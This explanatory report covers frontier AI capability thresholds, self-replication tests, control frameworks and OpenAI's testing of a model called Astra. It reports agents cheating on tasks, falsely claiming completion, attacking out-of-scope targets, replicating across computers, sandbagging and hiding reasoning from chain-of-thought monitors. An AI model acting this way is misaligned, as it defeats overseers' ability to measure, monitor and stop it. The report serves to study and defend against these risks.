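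Some failures may have had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A developer can't count on that reluctance, since another user might find a way around it.

The Trends Report gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded over 60% of the time. These success rates can't be compared directly with the first results, which measured the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

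The chance of escape can also be much lower than the 60% average. If replication took four steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves and persisting. If their chances at those four steps were 95%, 85%, 40% and 20%, the average would still be 60%, but they would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

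The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and that an agent in the real world would have to do everything in sequence without anyone noticing. It judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in those conditions and had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

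RepliBench is therefore more useful for ruling replication out than for showing that it is possible. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate. One that can do them might be able to replicate, but could still fail in practice. Failing the tasks is also only reassuring if the institute has thought of every route to replication. An agent that breaks into other people's computers, for example, doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent one.

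### From separate steps to working copies

*SOCK* (2025), which proposes another test of replication, argues that no standard benchmark covered the whole process. It also found that earlier tests often omitted persistence and gave too little weight to practical constraints, such as the cost of computing power.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Palisade Research, a security laboratory, instructed an agent to break into another computer and install a working copy of its model and harness there. They gave it no further help. To count as a success, the new copy had to respond to requests. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, and that some copies then broke into further computers, forming a chain.

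This is stronger evidence than success on separate tasks, because the agents had to join the steps together. It is also more recent, and models have improved a lot since the institute's summer 2025 results. But the researchers told the agents to replicate, and the agents did so in a test environment. The experiment shows that copies can work, but it doesn't show that they could pay for themselves or last a month while somebody was looking for them.

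In early 2026, METR studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run outside the company's controls. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that the agents could probably start a minimal one, but that it would probably fail if staff actively investigated. Agents could obtain substantial computing power with an employee's credentials, but they couldn't reliably hide extensive tampering with logs. METR found no sign that they were pursuing power over the long term or funding themselves.

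An agent can do this without wanting freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by whatever means they can find. Extra computing power helps them do that. METR's agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, as many of OpenAI's did in July.

The July incident is consistent with METR's assessment but makes it less reassuring. OpenAI could stop the agents once it investigated, but it was slow to notice that it needed to investigate.

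### Growth and removal

How dangerous a replicating agent would be depends on how quickly people could remove the copies, as well as on how quickly the agent could make them. Suppose each copy starts *s* new copies a week on average, and defenders shut down a share *d* of the existing ones. Then:

copies next week = copies this week × (1 + s − d)

Starting from 100 copies, the results after ten weeks are:

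| New copies per copy each week (*s*) | Share shut down each week (*d*) | Copies after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 619 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 163 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 163 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 35 |

In the first case the population grows by 20% a week, which would produce about 1.3 million copies if it continued for a year. Halving the agent's ability to copy itself reduces the number of copies after ten weeks from 619 to 163, and raising the weekly removal rate from 10% to 25% has the same effect. If removal outpaces copying, the population shrinks even though the agent is as capable as before. This matters because nobody can make an escaped agent less capable, but cloud companies and network owners may be able to get better at finding it.

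The copying rate depends partly on money. If a copy costs $120 a week to run and earns $150, and starting another costs $100, the weekly surplus of $30 pays for 0.3 of a new copy, so *s* is 0.3. If earnings fell by a fifth, to $120, there would be no surplus and the population could no longer grow. Copies on stolen computers would pay no rent, but the computers' owners would have strong reason to shut them down.

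Growth during a delay can take longer to reverse than the delay itself lasted. If nobody noticed the 100 copies for ten weeks, *d* would be zero during that time and the population would grow to 1,379. If defenders then began removing 40% a week, the population would fall by 10% a week and take about 25 weeks to return to 100.

Early removal also helps because a small number of copies may die out by chance. If copies start and stop at random, at average rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a single escaped copy and all its descendants have about a 1 in 3 chance of dying out. With ten copies, that chance falls to about 1 in 59,000.

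These rates are invented, and real ones wouldn't stay constant. Growth would slow as the agents ran out of computers that were easy to rent or break into. A larger population would probably be easier to spot, and if the copies were alike, one good method of recognising them might let defenders remove most of them in a day. But agents that learned from each shutdown could become harder to find, and the few that survived might start multiplying again.

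Removal should be easiest on the developer's own computers. Business Today reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and evaluations, and internal use of Codex. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Neither measure would help with a copy running on someone else's server, where removal would depend on the machine's owner, who might never have heard of the agent.

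### How OpenAI words the threshold

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" alongside cyberattack, persuasion and weapons. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with the thresholds described in the previous section, and the other two parts became research categories, which have no High or Critical level.

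OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to perform, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to carry out a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary. Another ability, "autonomous replication and adaptation", means that a model can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, obtain resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

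OpenAI said it was not tracking these abilities because its threat models for them were not mature enough, though they could qualify later. In the meantime, a model rated High or Critical in any tracked category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. For replication, the potential response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that both abilities belonged among the tracked categories. He argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly, cited RepliBench as evidence that replication was close, and thought it a mistake for a company to defend only against dangers it can describe in detail. There was a case for OpenAI's caution in April 2025, since a threshold isn't much use without a good test. That caution is harder to defend after the Palisade results. The tests are still imperfect, but OpenAI tracks biological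 weapons even though those tests are imperfect too.

The definition of replication also has a gap. It covers only severe harm that a model can cause "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An agent that spreads by breaking into computers uses a cyber capability, so it seems to fall outside the definition. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold may cover some such agents, but one that spread only by exploiting well-known flaws in badly protected computers might not reach the High level.

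OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes a broader approach, with three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do | How well it can avoid oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not as well as an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades a variety of detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
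| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Each tier combines skill at tasks with the ability to evade monitoring, and the two may not develop together. The framework doesn't say how to classify a model that outperforms every expert but is easy to monitor, or a mediocre one that is good at concealment. Replication appears only at tier 3, where one example is a model that can obtain resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures, so a less capable agent that copied itself widely would have no obvious place in the tiers.

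Tier 3 would also be hard to test for. If monitoring can't rule out that a model is evading control, a test that relies on the same monitoring can't either. OpenAI would do better to act when a model approaches tier 2, while tests still give useful information.

The framework also defines loss of control more broadly than usual. Its definition includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that stole money would meet this definition even if it stopped when told to.

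Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have the thresholds for automated research described earlier, but these are a poor warning sign for replication, because an agent might be able to keep itself running on rented computers without being good at research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* avoids this problem by assessing uncontrolled AI research and self-replication separately.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

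Regulators could also limit autonomy directly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, criticises rules that rely on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. European Union law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> basic arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that agents get much of their ability from calculation they do while running, such as searching through many possible plans. Two agents built on the same model could therefore pose very different risks.

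He thinks adding up the computation done during use wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers understand the effects of this computation less well than those of training. Several people may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. Agents can also save their results and reuse them later, so it isn't clear where one run ends and another begins.

He proposes a limit, *T*, on how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in. Regulators could allow *T* if strong evidence shows that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, on the assumption that one more action shouldn't make a great difference. Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent may take, the proposed limit and the evidence for its safety. They might count only actions that affect the outside world, such as using another company's software, and leave out the steps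 of the agent's reasoning.

The main objection is that the number of actions is a poor guide to harm. The online shop's agent might make 300 harmless tool calls while fixing a tax rule, but it could delete the customer database with one. Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk". He argues that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length, which is true, but so does the number of useful ones. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy avoids this problem because a sequence counts only if it is sufficient for a serious attack.

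Osogami would deal with the database by leaving inherently dangerous actions off the permitted list. Safety would then depend largely on the list, which is a form of containment. The list would have to be very restrictive, because a coding agent's command line lets it do almost anything in a single action, including starting a program that performs thousands more. Osogami says that an agent isn't fit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. Many of today's coding agents would probably fail that standard.

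Groups of agents are a further problem, because 1,000 agents limited to 100 actions each could still take 100,000 actions between them. Osogami suggests counting the actions of cooperating agents together, which a central controller could do if it knew they were cooperating. He has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, and OpenAI hadn't intended the collaboration between its agents in July.

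He also suggests the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit. The limit would be safer if the harness kept the count, because it would then be enforced. Even then, the person who steps in after *T* actions may approve the next batch without much thought, as Anthropic's users tended to.

A limit could still cut short an error that nobody has noticed. It would make more sense to vary the limit with the agent's access than to set one number for everything. The shop's agent could run for thousands of steps on a test copy of the website, but need a person's approval before its first change to the live one.

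## How is a model tested against a capability threshold?

Evaluators cannot test most capability thresholds directly, so they use proxies, which are safer or simpler tasks that resemble part of the dangerous task. They then judge what the results imply about the rest of that task.

### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on its testing of the model, describes every stage of this process. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether Astra had reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns help given to novices.

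Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. For example, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially knowledge gained through practice and the ability to tell why an experiment failed.

The proxy tasks follow from the threat model. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about each. Each question includes a mistake and the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. The procedures aren't available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

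To give models' scores a point of comparison, OpenAI had 12 other experts answer the questions. It used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, the preset score that suggests a model may have crossed the capability threshold.

Elicitation means trying to draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has testers use the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined criminal would look for ways around refusals. If the company planned to publish the weights, testers might also train the model further, as anyone who downloaded it could.

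Astra still refused some of the biology questions. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound:

| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
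| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The third result depends on the adjustment. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well short of the threshold, but declined to fully answer another 16. Its real ability could be anywhere between the unadjusted and adjusted scores. Giving the same questions to a version of Astra that doesn't refuse would have narrowed this range.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers usually run a task more than once, then decide whether to report the average, the most common answer or the best attempt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, gives an average success rate of 59% on a set of long attack scenarios. According to OpenAI, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average is a better guide to what one attempt would achieve, but the best attempt better shows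 what a patient attacker could do.

Scoring is easiest when a program can check whether the model succeeded. In many cybersecurity tests, testers hide a piece of text inside the target, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Other tasks need a person or another model to grade the answer, and the grader can be wrong.

The last stage is expert judgement. The test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company says laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

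### Why failing tells testers more than passing

Like RepliBench, most proxy tests are better at ruling out a capability than at showing that a model has it. A model that can't find the mistake in a laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that can find it may still be unable to help with the other stages. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that its own tests have this limitation.

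Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is over a threshold. They give it an easy proxy test that 95% of models over the threshold and half of those below it would pass.

- If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold falls to about 2%: (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5).
- If the model passes, the chance rises only to about 32%: (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5).

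OpenAI relied on failures of this kind when it decided that Astra was below the Critical threshold for biology. In one test, the model had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model can't do the harder task either. Astra scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and it also fell short on three similar tests. OpenAI calls the test thresholds preliminary, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

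A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. If testers use a poor harness or stop too early, perhaps 60% of the models over the threshold would pass. A failure would then lower the estimated chance that the model is over the threshold only from 20% to about 17%.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better harnesses and prompts after a model's release, and users may try things the testers didn't. Its framework therefore calls for the company to watch for new methods and reassess its tests as needed. Outside testers may have very little time. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception.

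A weak harness can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable, so it isn't a reason to doubt a genuine success. Evaluators still have to decide whether the model succeeded in the intended way and how much the success proves about the threshold.

### What ten runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step network attack. In April 2026, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

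| Successes in 10 runs | Observed rate | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |
| 0 | 0% | up to about 26% |

The first two ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If a tester calculated such intervals for many tests, at least 95% of them would contain the true rate. The last row is a one-sided bound. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 0.26. So a model that failed all ten attempts might still succeed about a quarter of the time.

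The ranges for 3 and 6 successes overlap heavily. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but evaluators would need more runs, or results from other tests, to be confident of that.

Even a real doubling of the success rate might come from a small improvement at each step. If the steps are independent, an agent with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish the whole attack about 27% of the time. With a 98% chance at each step, it would finish about 52% of the time.

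Three successes are still enough to show that a model can carry out such an attack in the simulation. Small samples are a much bigger problem for ruling a capability out. Testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on the success rate below 1%. That many runs is practical for a short quiz but hard to do for a task that takes an agent hours.

Testers can learn more from each run by recording how far the agent got. Ten runs that all stop at step 5 are more reassuring than ten that stop at step 31, although both sets contain no successes.

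### A trial with 153 novices

The thresholds for weapons mostly concern uplift, so the most direct test compares how well people perform a task with and without a model. In one such trial, researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them practical laboratory work. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Of the 77 people with a model, 4 completed the work (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without one (6.6%).

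Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more able people, and real laboratory work is a much better proxy than a written quiz. The result is a reason not to read too much into quiz scores. In June 2025, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, yet models from about that time did not measurably help these novices to finish.

The trial does not show that the models were useless either. With only nine successes in total, the models' effect on a novice's chance of success could plausibly be anything from a decrease of about 10 percentage points to an increase of 7, which would double it. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

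Trials like this are also slow. By October 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old, and newer ones had become much better at answering questions about laboratory work. A developer that waited for a new trial before each release would fall far behind its competitors, so it is more realistic to run trials occasionally and use them to check how the results of cheaper tests should be interpreted.

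### How long a task can the model complete?

METR's "time horizon" is a measure of how long a task an agent can complete alone, and so bears on the autonomy thresholds. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on them and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

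Take a hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.8. It would complete about 83% of one-hour tasks and 17% of 16-hour tasks. If someone needed it to succeed 80% of the time, they could only give it tasks of up to about 1.2 hours. (The horizon refers to how long a person would take. The model itself may finish much faster.)

The measure makes it possible to compare models that would score close to 0% or 100% on any single test. But it is only indirect evidence about a dangerous capability, since a model that can write ordinary software for four hours may be unable to plan an attack for that long.

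How testers count cheating can also change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose the hypothetical model appears to succeed at 6 of 10 eight-hour tasks, but cheats on 3 of those 6. With the same β, the estimated horizon would be about 11 hours if testers count cheating as success, 4 hours if they count it as failure, and 6 hours if they leave those runs out. None of these choices is obviously right, because a model that cheats might have been able to complete the task properly, but the run doesn't show whether it could.

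Testers can use the same method for narrower questions. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any reasoning. It put the 50% horizon at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though it warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect reasoning the model doesn't write down.

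### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI had only a few days of results when it first said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It ran further tests before concluding that the model had reached that level.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which the model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI found that in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. Astra may have relied on memory in other tasks too, so the score is weaker evidence of its ability to develop attacks than it looks.

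To remove this advantage, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less computation. It also found and used two flaws that had not been public, which is better evidence of skill because the model could not have memorised the answers.

In another test, OpenAI gave the models 22 targets resembling software in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. Unlike the difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10, this one is too large to attribute to luck, because two equally good models would differ by that much in only about 4 of every 1,000 such comparisons.

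The expert-led tests came closest to the threshold's wording. The experts could supervise Astra for safety but, to keep human intervention out, could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. Its first successful attack on a widely used browser took 29 hours, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

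Irregular's results are more mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest challenges, though seven is too few to rule much out. If they were a random sample of such targets, a true success rate of up to about 35% would still be compatible with no successes.

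These findings are in some tension, since OpenAI describes the browser and operating system it tested as hardened, and Irregular saw no success against targets it considered fully hardened. Outsiders can't tell whether the two mean the same thing by "hardened", because OpenAI has withheld the names and configurations of its targets. It has good reason to, since some copies of the software may still have the flaws.

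Astra's full ability may be greater than these results suggest, because the scores OpenAI published on 1 September came from the version it offers to vetted defenders, which still refuses some requests. In OpenAI's tests of usefulness for defensive work, that version completed about 92% of the tasks that involve demonstrating a flaw and 77% of those that involve simulated attacks.

The published evidence easily supports the claim that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. The definite finding that the model has this capability is a reasonable judgement, but the evidence does not prove it, because the company describes complete attacks on only two systems.

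### Tests that are too easy, and models that cheat

Once a model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer show whether a later model is better. OpenAI retired the tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity for this reason, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. New tests solve the problem only for a while. Tests in which the model attacks current real software stay useful longer, because there are always harder targets, but they cost more to run, and a success is harder to compare with earlier results.

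Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In one retired biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. Some early versions of Astra worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was exactly one. OpenAI uses a version of one of its cybersecurity tests that keeps the agent offline, and a second agent checks that each successful attack used the intended flaw. These measures make cheating harder, but the second agent can make mistakes.

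A developer can also train its models to cheat less. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved and added decoys, pieces of nearby infrastructure that an honest agent should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the real task in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI rightly says that this is limited evidence about other settings, but the result does make Astra's scores on similar tests easier to trust.

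### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

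One remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue them, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A judge shown the real record and Astra's simulated one mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. However, testers would count a model as unaware if it noticed a test but didn't mention it.

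A model that recognizes it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of propensity, but it can also undermine tests of capability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To see whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

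Astra was following instructions, so these results show that it can underperform on purpose, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this covertly. That also weakens the company's earlier proposal to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's score. Testers can calculate an upper bound for refusals because they can count them, but not for wrong answers if they don't know which ones were deliberate.

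Astra does seem limited in what it can hide. OpenAI gave it difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly while it wrote software. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected this. So a model like Astra may be able to hide a deliberate wrong answer more easily than a long plan.

### Testing without safeguards

A test without safeguards examines a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use, so the safeguards are usually tested separately. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, according to OpenAI. This gives a better picture of the product. However, a criminal can rephrase a refused request and try again, and the answers that get through are not all equally dangerous, so the refusal rate does not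 measure the share of risk removed.

Tests can also cause harm, as one of OpenAI's did in July. Developers have responded by isolating tests more strictly and using harmless substitutes. To test whether Astra could predict how viruses enter cells, OpenAI used unpublished results from experiments that academics had already done with viruses unable to reproduce, so the model didn't have to design anything dangerous.

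The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated every tool and website. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions said more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Everything was simulated, so none of these attacks could hurt anybody. But Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. Making a test safer tends to make it less realistic, and therefore easier to recognise as a test. Better simulations can reduce this problem, but testers will probably have to accept some loss of realism for the most dangerous capabilities.

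### "Cannot rule out" or proof?

A developer with uncertain results can restrict a model if it can't rule out that the model is over the threshold, or it can wait for proof. For a biological weapon, the clearest proof would be a successful attack. Waiting is more dangerous when the test is weak or slow. If OpenAI had waited for its firm finding on Astra, it would have spent another 25 days developing and testing the model under weaker controls.

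Restricting a model unnecessarily also does harm, because the developer loses sales and people with legitimate work lose a useful tool. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If mid-2025 models are any guide, some researchers whose requests are blocked may be giving up help to prevent an uplift that nobody has yet measured. In cybersecurity, delaying a model's release can also leave defenders without help in finding flaws that attackers may find by other means.

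If someone could put a figure on both errors, the choice would be simple. It makes sense to restrict a model when the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds:

cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed crossing)

Suppose a needless restriction costs $200 million, and releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards causes $20 billion of expected harm. Restricting a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. In the earlier example, a model that failed the easy proxy still had a 2% chance of being over the threshold, so even a clear failure would not be enough to release it unrestricted.

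A company may do this calculation differently from the public. If it expects to pay for only $1 billion of the harm, its break-even point is about 17%, so it would release the model after the failed proxy, a sensible choice from its own point of view.

No test can bring the chance that a model has a dangerous capability down to zero, so a cautious enough company could use a "cannot rule out" rule to restrict every model. The rule needs a stated level of doubt, such as 1% or 5%, and a description of the evidence that would lift the restriction. OpenAI has suggested laboratory studies as evidence for biology, but it has not said what result would be good enough.

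How much evidence is needed can also depend on the restriction. Stricter isolation during testing causes relatively little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a serious suspicion should be enough to justify it. Withholding a finished model from everyone for months is much more disruptive, so a developer should normally gather better evidence first, while less disruptive restrictions are in place.

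## What happens when a threshold is crossed?

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has many options short of abandoning the model. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of how much each burdens the developer.

| Response | Harm it makes less likely | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding safeguards | Misuse, if the safeguard refuses or blocks requests; harm nobody asked for, if it monitors the model's actions | Requests that get through after rewording; actions the monitor misses |
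| Releasing only to vetted users | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by a vetted user, or by a thief with that user's password; anything the model does unasked |
| Switching functions off by default | Misuse of those functions | The ability is still in the model, so a user may find a way round the block |
| Limiting internal use | Harm the model does unasked inside the company; misuse by staff | Anything customers do with models already on sale |
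| Withholding the weights | Misuse by people who remove the safeguards on their own computers | Misuse through the developer's own service; theft of the weights |
| Delaying release | Misuse by customers, until the release | Harm during testing and internal use |
| Pausing training | Harm during training; the arrival of a more capable model | Any harm from models that already exist |

The order is only rough, because a company that never meant to publish its weights loses nothing by withholding them, while another company can lose its lead from a few weeks' delay.

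If a company delays a model's release, the model can still do harm while the company tests and uses it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Pausing training doesn't stop customers from misusing models already on the market. A developer worried about both risks therefore has to combine several responses.

Refusals are among the cheapest safeguards, but they aren't very reliable against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI tested Astra with requests for help with cyberattacks, worded to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried five times would get at least one answer about 36% of the time from Astra and 93% of the time from Sol. A real attacker might do better by learning from each refusal. But repeated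 attempts attract attention, and OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI used most of these responses on Astra. It was already slowing down when it first suspected that the model might be Critical. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, which affected some of Astra's training.

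On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Eleven days later, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

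OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI added protection against both routes to harm. It strengthened the model's refusals and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop it. The monitor covers use by both customers and staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra and similar models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

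The monitor will sometimes stop honest work too. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect, stops. The API's stricter rule is probably safer, since Anthropic's users approved nearly every request they saw.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cybersecurity functions switched off for ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them, and that OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), the company sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The people it vets are therefore also its customers, so it has a commercial reason to admit more of them, as well as a good safety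 reason, since defenders need the help.

One of the safeguards, monitoring the model's reasoning, had become weaker just as OpenAI came to rely on it more. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded even on tasks that involved sabotage. OpenAI replies that it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra behaved better overall. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past tasks in simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But this is only weak reassurance, because Astra might have received fewer flags if its reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour.

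### Had OpenAI already crossed its own line?

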